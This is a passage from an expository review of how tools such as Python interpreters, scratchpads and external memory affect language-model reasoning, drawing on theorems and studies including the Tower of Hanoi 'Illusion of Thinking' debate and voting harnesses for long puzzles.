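The oracle is an idealized case of supplied capability because it holds information that nobody can derive. Python usually doesn't provide information of that kind. Lin and Xu compare the oracle to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into a fixed-length code, but the steps of SHA-256 are public, and a sufficiently careful model could work through them in text. In practice, the length of the calculation and the risk of error prevent this.

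Lin and Xu address length with a second theorem, about *feasible support*. They define a strategy as the set of all solutions that use the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model can write out at least one of those solutions within a budget of *B* tokens, counting the prompt, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A program that checks every number up to *n* takes a few dozen tokens whether *n* is a hundred or ten million, while checking them in prose takes at least *n* steps. So for any budget, some problem is large enough that the strategy fits as a program but not as prose.

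This describes interpreters better, but it depends on a budget that includes every token the model writes and none of the operations Python performs. Ten million checks therefore use none of the budget when the interpreter runs them. The theorem also compares strategies rather than answers. A model can't add up the whole numbers to ten million one at a time in text, but it can get the same sum by multiplying ten million by ten million and one and halving the result. For problems with a shortcut like this, a model without an interpreter may need the mathematical insight to find it, while a model with one can just run a loop.

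Both theorems compare a language model that has a tool with the same model alone, so they show that the model and tool together can do more, but not how much the model contributes. In the oracle example, a trivial program could pass on the question and copy the answer, whereas the loop example requires understanding the problem well enough to write the right loop. Experiments are needed to find out how many real problems resemble either example.

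### Competition problems with and without Python

In the pass@k experiment described earlier, extra attempts made up for much of Python's advantage on one test but almost none of it on a harder one. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems, Lin and Xu's model with Python led the text-only model by 15 percentage points on the first attempt and by 7 points, or two problems, after 256 attempts. On 512 harder olympiad-style problems, its lead shrank only from 15 points to 14.

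Lin and Xu tested whether Python helps only with problems that are mostly calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each of the 512 problems from 1, for abstract problems that no computation can solve, to 5, for direct applications of a textbook algorithm. The model with Python had its largest lead on the most algorithmic problems, but it also led by about 9 points on those with low ratings, which depend more on insight.

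The model's solutions suggest how Python helped. One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers *m* and *n*, both up to 100, for which a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* of another fits inside a particular circle. The model reduced the geometry to an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and counted 940. This looks like a joint success, since the model had to find the equation itself but couldn't have tested that many pairs by hand. In another problem, the model used Python to try special cases before returning to algebra.

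Part of the 9-point lead on "insight" problems may instead come from finding answers without the insight. Gemini was given a solution idea when it rated the problems, and a problem whose published solution takes insight may still have an answer that a computer can find by searching. The grading checked only final answers, so a correct guess from numerical experiments earned as much credit as a derivation.

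The model with Python also had the extra training mentioned earlier, which may account for some of its lead if reinforcement learning can add to what a model solves in 256 attempts, as the curriculum method suggests. Otherwise, the lead must come from Python. Lin and Xu had also trained a text-only model on the same problems, and that model would have been a better comparison.

A study with matched training found a much smaller effect, though with a search tool instead of Python. Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions that need a search. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 5 that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed 1 that the base model had solved. Chance could easily produce a split of 5 to 1. On mathematics problems without tools, the trained model gained 3 and lost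 3. They conclude that training with tools expands what an agent can do, but also find that it works by shifting the model toward strategies it already had. If both findings hold up, the training is elicitation, and the new answers come from combining old strategies with information from the search.

### Correct answers with weaker reasoning

Grading only the final answer can also hide a change in how the model reaches that answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that scores based only on final answers may diverge from scores that also require valid reasoning. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked for this effect in models with interpreters. Their employer, Megagon Labs, says the paper was accepted for ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

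Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not enough by itself, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, at 19.3 points, while GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about a point. The researchers also had GPT-5 compare correct solutions and judge which version of each model had reasoned with fewer errors. It chose the version without the interpreter 52.4% of the time on average, and 58.6% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. With Python, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more unjustified leaps and assumptions, a pattern the researchers call *tool-induced myopia*. In a typical case, a model searched numerically for the minimum of an expression but never showed that no smaller value exists.

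The average preference is slight, and it doesn't hold for the two models whose accuracy improved most. The judge preferred the solutions written with Python very narrowly for o4-mini and by 58.6% to 41.3% for Claude Opus 4. A second measure, the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, rose for all seven models, by 2.6 points on average. But this measure counts against any valid method that differs from the reference, including a valid computation. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found myopia in 54.3% of them. Since they picked these for being suspicious, the figure doesn't show how common the problem is overall.

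Whether a numerical search is worse reasoning also depends on the purpose. It may be good evidence for someone who wants a number, but it is no substitute for a proof. For judging what a model can do, it matters more that many of these models could reach the same answers by derivation when they had no interpreter, so a solution that relies mostly on Python does not show that the model needed it.

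To discourage this habit, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt telling it to use code only as a source of hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that GPT-4.1 scored without Python. The differences are small, but they suggest that much of the accuracy gained from Python came from answers the model could compute but not derive. Training GPT-4.1 on pairs of better and worse solutions avoided this trade-off. The trained model scored 27.6% with Python, and the judge preferred its reasoning to the original model's 58.2% of the time.

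## Scratchpads and external memory

A scratchpad is a space where a model writes intermediate results and reads them back before it answers. It does not carry out the steps of a program, as a Python interpreter does, but models with a scratchpad solve problems that they otherwise fail.

A model can keep intermediate work inside or outside its context. A model without tools uses its context as a scratchpad when it writes out its reasoning, which is also known as chain of thought. An external memory, such as a notes file, is a tool.

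### Why writing adds steps

Most large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines what the layer below computed for that token and for the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model must output its next token. A longer input adds more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers, so the number of operations that can build on one another stays the same. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this as vast parallel computation with limited serial computation.

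Writing removes the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A result that took the whole stack of layers to compute is then available to the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on it.

Suppose five cups labeled A to E stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time. A model that writes down the order after each swap produces this record:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
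|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 3 | A C B D E |
| 3 and 5 | A C E D B |

Each row of the scratchpad depends only on the row above and one swap, which a single pass can handle. A model that has to give the final order immediately must combine all the swaps within its layers. It can merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results, but each round of merging takes up layers, so a long enough list needs more layers than the model has.

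It is easier to tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of swaps (its parity) than to find the final order of the cups. Parity depends only on how many swaps there are, and a transformer can count many items at once. The final order also depends on the sequence of the swaps, so counting isn't enough.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a problem of this type, in which each item on a list rearranges five objects in one of 60 ways. Models that wrote the running result after every item made no mistakes on lists of up to 128 items. Without writing anything, two-layer models kept track of about 8 items, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110.

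### The first scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad for language models in *Show Your Work*. To add 29 and 57, their models wrote out the sum and the carry for each column. The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on numbers with at most eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, and they also solved some sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model failed. In another test, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated polynomials after seeing four worked examples. It got 20.1% right with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. Reasoning models now routinely write long intermediate text, so these scores are of historical interest.

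Filling in a scratchpad is a skill. Nye and colleagues trained the large model to predict the output of short Python programs. When it answered directly, it got 10.3% of the test programs right after training on 374 programming tasks, but 5.1% when it first wrote out the variables line by line. After training on about 17,000 more programs, the scratchpad score rose to 17.3% and the direct score fell to 5.1%.

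A scratchpad also adds information to the training examples, which might have explained the gains. To check this, Nye and colleagues took models trained to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer without one. The earlier training gave no significant benefit, which suggests that the models needed the scratchpad while answering.

### What more writing makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as the number of written steps grows. For an input of *n* tokens:

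| Written steps | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only highly parallel problems, such as counting |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Anything that needs a fixed number of states and one reading of the input, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a conventional algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

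These results assume that the numbers inside the transformer become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. The proofs that a transformer can do something also assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism by which it uses information from earlier tokens) and a small change to how standard models rescale their internal values. The claims that a transformer cannot solve particular problems rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

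*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that precision stays fixed, as it does in real models. Without written steps, such a transformer can't even compute parity on long enough inputs. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can. In the proof, the transformer writes the output of one gate at each step and looks up earlier outputs as needed. The weights already contain the circuit's wiring diagram, and each input length may require a different transformer.

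The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. He and colleagues tested a related problem, also with 60 possible answers, that a single pass could in principle solve at any length. The models they trained to answer without writing out steps scored only 25% on lists of 128 items. Larger models also fall well short of what written steps make possible. In another test, they described rotations of an object in words, listed the effect of each, and asked for the final orientation. One written line per rotation would be enough, but Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, even when it wrote out its full reasoning.

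Limits, by contrast, apply to every trained model, because training can't teach a model to compute something that no setting of its weights can compute. This remains true when a model is trained to do the work in one pass, without written steps. Li and colleagues show the effect in a small experiment on rearrangements of five objects. They trained some models to predict the running result at every position in the input. This gave the models the same information as written steps, but they couldn't read their earlier results back. Their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the results down solved the task.

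The limit hardly matters on many ordinary questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and produced almost no gain on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

### Replacing the notes with dots

Written steps give a model something to read back, but they also give it more tokens to process before it answers. Researchers can separate the two effects by replacing the steps with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. Like a dummy tool, the filler gives the model the same amount of space but no useful content.

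Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The task is to determine whether any three items on a list, each a short row of digits, add up to a multiple of ten in every column. On lists of 12 items, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, without dots before its answer and 100% with them. Every dot passes through all the layers, so the model can add up different pairs of items at different dots at the same time. But the dots don't carry results back to the bottom layer, so they add only parallel computation, not serial computation.

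The small transformer learned to use dots only when its training also included written solutions whose steps didn't depend on one another. When the steps in those solutions built on earlier results, or when the training contained only dots, it generally did no better with dots than without them.

Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 gained nothing, but Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without written reasoning. The gain was much larger in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), where filler raised the score of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

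Brauer and colleagues also decoded intermediate values from the model's internal state. With filler dots, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to give the model more room for its usual single pass rather than a hidden form of step-by-step reasoning.

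Filler, which adds computation but no content, can be enough when a problem splits into independent parts or takes only a few dependent steps, but a chain of dependent steps too long for a single pass needs the content of the notes. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps of their small transformers with filler, accuracy on the 60-way problem dropped from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. They also let four open reasoning models finish reasoning on competition mathematics, then erased the reasoning before the models answered, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from forcing models trained to reason at length to answer in an unfamiliar way, so the small transformers provide clearer evidence.

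### A model with unlimited memory

A context has a maximum length, so a scratchpad inside it eventually fills up. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) asked what a model could compute with an external memory that never fills up. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, to a store of named values. In each cycle, a short program fetches an instruction from the store, inserts any values it refers to, and sends it to the model. The program then saves the values that the model assigns in its reply, one of which is the next instruction.

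Schuurmans hand-wrote prompts that make this system simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any algorithm given enough time and memory. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, so the model has to respond correctly in at most 30 different situations. The simulation requires no change to the model's weights, but it relies on unlimited memory and on the model giving the same correct reply every time.

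The surrounding program also does some of the computation, by finding the assignments in the model's replies and adding or subtracting one to move along the memory. Schuurmans deliberately kept these operations too simple to be universal by themselves, but *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still considers that they weaken the result. It argues that a language model can be universal without external memory.

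Universality is weak evidence of a model's capability. Flan-U-PaLM only looks up what to do next in this system, so a table with 30 entries could replace it. The system would also be too slow to be practical for most algorithms.

### Models that can't look back

External memory makes a more practical difference to *state space models*, an alternative to transformers. A transformer can look back at every token in its context, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size summary with each new token, so it needs less computation for long texts but can lose details.

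Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, prove that a model that keeps only a fixed-size summary of its text must eventually fail at tasks like adding longer and longer numbers, however much reasoning it writes. Its answer depends only on its summary when it starts to answer. The number of possible sums grows about tenfold with every digit and eventually exceeds the number of summaries the model can hold.

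A memory tool removes this limit if the model can use it repeatedly. In most of the experiments by Malach and colleagues, the tool let a model place a pointer in the text, including text the model had written, move it one token left or right, and read the token there. Mamba, a state space model with 130 million parameters, was trained on worked additions of numbers with up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error.

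The table gives results on other tasks. LSTM is an older design that also has a fixed amount of memory, and Pythia is a transformer. Each entry is the greatest length at which the model scored above 5%, followed by its score at that length. The scores come from the best of several training runs.

| Task | Longest in training | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) |
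| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) |
| Evaluating a network of true/false rules | 10 nodes | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle | 8 disks | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

The tool for the network of rules was a search command that returned every line containing a given name. Pythia's low scores show that this small transformer did not learn to generalize far beyond its training lengths, but other transformers may do better.

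Malach and colleagues also varied the tool for addition. When Mamba had to predict the pointers' output instead of reading it, the model did badly even on five-digit numbers. With one calculator call, it was perfect on five-digit numbers but generalized little or not at all to longer ones. The calculator could do the entire sum, but the model still had to copy both numbers into the call. A tool that only read back single digits helped more because it made up for the model's difficulty in copying long numbers.

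However, the models had to learn the method of addition from training examples in which the researchers wrote out every pointer movement and carry. The theorem behind the experiments also assumes training records from a machine that already solves the task.

### Memory in coding agents

Agents that work on software can use the files as memory, rereading them as needed. Malach and colleagues trained a Mamba and a Pythia model, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on about 100,000 records of agents fixing a bug in programs of up to 16 files. The fix was to pass a variable through a chain of functions. On small programs, Pythia did better when it imitated a capable coding agent, fixing over 90% of them. On programs larger than those in training, Mamba stayed more accurate, provided the agent in the records edited a few files, ran the code and then continued. Mamba failed on these larger programs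 when the agent in the records read everything and then made all its edits at once. The experiment covers only one artificial bug, but it agrees with the theorem that a model with fixed memory needs to consult the tool repeatedly.

Scratchpads grow with the computation and can become unreliable over long sequences, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). They also don't check that one step follows from another. If an agent writes a wrong conclusion in its notes, it may later treat that conclusion as an established fact.

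### Does a blank page elicit or supply?

The main argument for calling a scratchpad's gains elicited is that it starts out with no knowledge in it, so the model reads only what it wrote or copied there. The tool-only baseline is zero unless whoever operates the scratchpad supplies a method. The early Python experiments show that a model without enough practice may do worse with a scratchpad than without one. A transformer can usually get the same benefit by writing notes in its context, if there is room left.

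However, storage can make an otherwise impossible computation possible. A model with fixed memory can't reliably add numbers of any length, regardless of the prompt or number of attempts, but it can with a memory tool. The system that operates the storage can also be very simple. Malach and colleagues' proof uses a learner that only matches strings against its training examples, and Schuurmans's system would still run if a table of 30 entries replaced the language model. If a capability remains after the model is replaced with something this simple, the storage seems to supply it.

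But those simple operators succeed only because someone has already given them the method, in the training records or in the handwritten prompts. So storage doesn't supply the capability the way a calculator supplies the product of two numbers. If the model could have kept the same notes in its context without the tool, the gain is elicited. If the notes don't fit in its context, the success depends on both the model's method and the tool's storage.

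The same notes file can therefore either elicit capability or supply it, depending on the model and the length of the task. An experimenter can test which by removing the file and letting the model write as many notes in its own context as it wrote in the file. If the model then performs as well as it did with the file, the file only elicited the capability. If it performs worse only once the notes no longer fit in its context, the file supplied capability by providing extra space.

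## Tower of Hanoi and other long puzzles

Written steps let a model do longer calculations, but it still has to get every step right. To test how many steps models can complete without a mistake, researchers use puzzles with simple rules and long solutions. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

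The solution turns each puzzle into two smaller ones. To move *N* disks, move the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the other *N* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves therefore follows the rule $T(N) = 2T(N-1) + 1$. One disk takes one move, which gives

$$T(N) = 2^N - 1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255 and 15 disks take 32,767. A program that prints the moves is the same length for any number of disks:

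```python
def solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

A model could know this method perfectly and still make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves for 8 disks.

### Accuracy collapses as disks are added

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used the puzzle to test reasoning models, models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. The models had to list every move without tools, and a simulator checked each one. The team analyzed 25 answers from each model for each number of disks and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer. With long reasoning, Claude solved nearly all 5-disk puzzles. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks and solved almost none beyond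 that. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit.

The team found similar collapses in three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Solution length did not predict which puzzle was hardest. Models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but often went wrong by the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

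Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive solution to the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same number of disks. They had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one, so they concluded that the models were bad at carrying out logical steps. The models may already have known the method, though, in which case supplying it gave them no new information. To address this, the team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. But the method they supplied for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search that backs up at every dead end. Following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself, so the Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence for their conclusion.

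Accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of understanding. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it solves an $N$-disk puzzle with probability $p^{2^N-1}$. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and fewer than 1% with 9. Real mistakes were less regular. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

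### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, after asking four models for a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore write a method that it could not carry out for 8 disks. This does not show that it could have worked out the method itself, because the program is a standard beginners' exercise that the model had probably seen many times in training.

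Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching the limit on answer length, or stopping early to avoid it. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, well past the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised paper that with 8 disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50, so the models made mistakes long before they ran out of space. Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the original study had counted these cases as failures. The revised version omits these cases and Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

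*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the effect of answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently at Tower of Hanoi with about 8 or more disks. But it succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a case with very few valid solutions.

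Tools also help when the full answer would fit within a model's output limit. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates 44 kinds of problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, and leaves out any problem whose solution would exceed that limit. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three.

### Keeping track of the disks

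In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at smaller puzzle sizes when they used a tool to move the disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. The tool moved one disk at a time, reported the new position and blocked illegal moves, which should have helped if the models knew which move to make but lost track of the disks. Instead, they often returned to an earlier position and repeated the moves they had made from it. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the solution in one piece may let a model recall a memorized sequence. They ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

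This tool did the bookkeeping but didn't suggest moves. That may be why it didn't help, since a later study of another model, o4-mini, found that most of its mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi came from choosing the wrong move.

Feedback can help with other puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares direct answers with repeated attempts in which the model can check its work. Checking raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 28.6% to 33.3% when it used long reasoning, and the gain reached 30 points for a model without such reasoning. A model can therefore probably do some of the checker's work itself by reasoning longer.

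### Interpreter, simulated code and scratchpad

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) compared several kinds of help on Apple's four puzzles. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and their counterparts without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. In one condition, the model wrote a program and a Python interpreter ran it. In another, the model wrote the program and worked through it in text itself. In the scratchpad condition, the model wrote its answer in up to five installments and carried notes from one to the next.

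Each model made five attempts at each of six sizes, from 3 to 13 disks, blocks, pairs or checkers of each color. The table shows total successes out of 30.

| Puzzle | Model | No tool | Simulated code | Scratchpad | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Qwen 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
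| Tower of Hanoi | Qwen 3 Thinking | 6 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| Blocks World | Qwen 3 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Blocks World | Qwen 3 Thinking | 10 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| River Crossing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| River Crossing | Other three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the interpreter, every model solved every Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but with simulated code or a scratchpad, no model solved a puzzle with 9 or more disks. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which Python and the models executed the same programs.

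Success on Blocks World depended more on the model. All four models had the same interpreter, but only the two reasoning models solved every puzzle with it, so their success came from both the model and the tool. The scratchpad more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's score on Blocks World. It elicited that gain, because the model wrote the notes itself.

The remaining failures are harder to interpret. No model solved Checker Jumping by any method, even with three checkers of each color. A short program that tries every sequence of moves would solve that case, so the cause may be the prompt or the answer format. DeepSeek-R1's River Crossing score is also doubtful. It includes 16 successes with seven or more pairs, but Song and colleagues say they kept the three-person boat from Apple's study, and puzzles of that size can't be solved with it. Either the boat was larger or the grading missed errors.

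### What each side meant by reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues take reasoning to include understanding a problem, exploring possible solutions and carrying out the steps. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could give the answer instantly. By that standard, a Python interpreter improves the answer but not the reasoning. Lawsen counts the algorithm as the reasoning and calls writing out the moves "typing". Song and colleagues think a test with tools better reflects a model's reasoning, and point out that people don't solve very long problems in their heads either.

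The two sides differ mostly in their definitions, not their predictions. Both can accept that the models knew the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and could not follow it reliably for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues make a further, testable argument when they ask how a model that cannot reliably perform sequential steps could be expected to write complex code. The Tower of Hanoi program is too short to settle this, but it shows that a model can write a correct procedure well before it can carry that procedure out.

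### A puzzle without a published solution

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a task built from random formulas to rule out memorized solutions. "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.

Each formula is a list of terms. Each term names three of 12 switches and is true when all three are on. Each example shows which switches are on, which terms are active, and a label that is 1 if an odd number of active terms are true and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 examples, and has to name the three switches in the next term. There are 220 ways to choose three switches, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

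In symbols, the label is

$$y = a_1M_1(v) \oplus \dots \oplus a_gM_g(v) \oplus M_{g+1}(v)$$

where *v* lists the switches that are on, $M_j(v)$ is 1 if term *j* is true, and $a_j$ is 1 if that term is active. The symbol ⊕ means adding and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. The next term is active in every example, and later terms never are.

Suppose the first term needs switches 1, 4 and 7, and the second needs 2, 4 and 9. In one example, every switch is on except 3 and 8, so both known terms are true and cancel out. If the label is 1, the unknown term must also be true, so it can't include switch 3 or 8. After enough examples like this, only three switches remain.

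With 255 known terms, about half are active in any example, so the model must check about 4,000 terms across the 32 examples. Each check is trivial, but overlooking one term spoils about a quarter of the labels. Koplow and colleagues also simulated solvers that ignored either the examples or some or all of the known terms. None could solve the task with 31 or more known terms, which suggests the task has no easy shortcut. Because the model always receives the correct earlier terms, its mistakes on one step do not carry over to the next.

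The first tests used four small Qwen models with 4 or 30 billion parameters. Without tools, the best model did well with few known terms but fell close to chance with 31. When the models could run Python up to ten times, the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model was nearly perfect on the larger problems, and the smaller reasoning model also stayed accurate. The two models without long reasoning did better with Python than without it, but their accuracy still fell as the number of terms grew.

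Larger models could do more without tools, but their accuracy also collapsed. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

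Four of Sol's six failures with code at 255 terms were server errors. Sol's perfect score at 15 terms without tools shows that it could find a method and carry it out on a small case. At 127 terms, it lacked a way to repeat the method's steps many more times without error.

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing a program helps even when the model can't run it, perhaps by clarifying the method. They used runs in which the two small reasoning models had solved a step with 31 known terms by running code. The models kept the whole record, including the successful program and its output, but could no longer run anything. They were then given new examples for the next step and could revise their answer three times. Accuracy over 500 trials was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing. The control shows that a working program was of almost no use to these models unless something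 else could run it. It does not measure how much they lost, because they were already near chance without tools at this size.

### One step at a time

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried to make models more reliable without having software work out any moves. They put the solution strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. In each call, a harness gave the model the current position and prompted it for one move and the resulting position. The next call started from that new position and did not include the model's earlier reasoning.

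In Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini got any given step wrong in at most 8% of attempts. That error rate is far too high for the 4,095 moves a 12-disk solution takes, but most of the mistakes disappear if the harness samples each step several times and takes a vote. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with using a similar method to solve a puzzle of about a million moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at about 8 disks even when it wrote only a few moves at a time, but its prompt didn't include the strategy and its answers weren't put to a vote.

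Voting was less effective in Checker Jumping, where mistakes clustered on a few hard steps. On some of these, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. It usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly, for example by leaving out one checker from a long row of identical ones. Other models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty depended partly on the model.

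Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD) gives the model more context when it is unsure. If repeated answers for the next step all agree, the harness accepts that answer. Otherwise, it prompts the model to continue for eight steps from both the current position and the previous one. It discards continuations that contradict moves already made, then takes votes until one answer leads by three. With 12 checkers of each color, o4-mini solved 0% of puzzles one step at a time, 16% with voting and 56% with LEAD. With 13 of each color, which takes 195 moves, it solved 76% with LEAD.

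This gain was elicited from the model, because the harness only passed along positions, compared answers and counted votes. LEAD used about 7 million tokens for each 195-move solution, compared with about 460,000 for single steps without voting. A program for the Tower of Hanoi takes a few thousand tokens at most and works for any number of disks.

A model can know a procedure without carrying it out reliably, and its reliability depends partly on how much its work is checked. In these puzzles, the interpreter mainly contributes reliable execution. Whether that counts as supplied capability depends on how much computation the model gets without the interpreter. If the model gets one attempt, long solutions are possible only with the interpreter. With millions of tokens and a careful harness, some of the same solutions can be elicited from the model without it.

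## Olympiad geometry and its symbolic engines

In the long puzzles, the interpreter repeated steps that the model had specified. In AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the tool derives almost the whole proof, and a language model only adds points to the diagram when the tool gets stuck. Other researchers have since solved most of the same problems without the language model.

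### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

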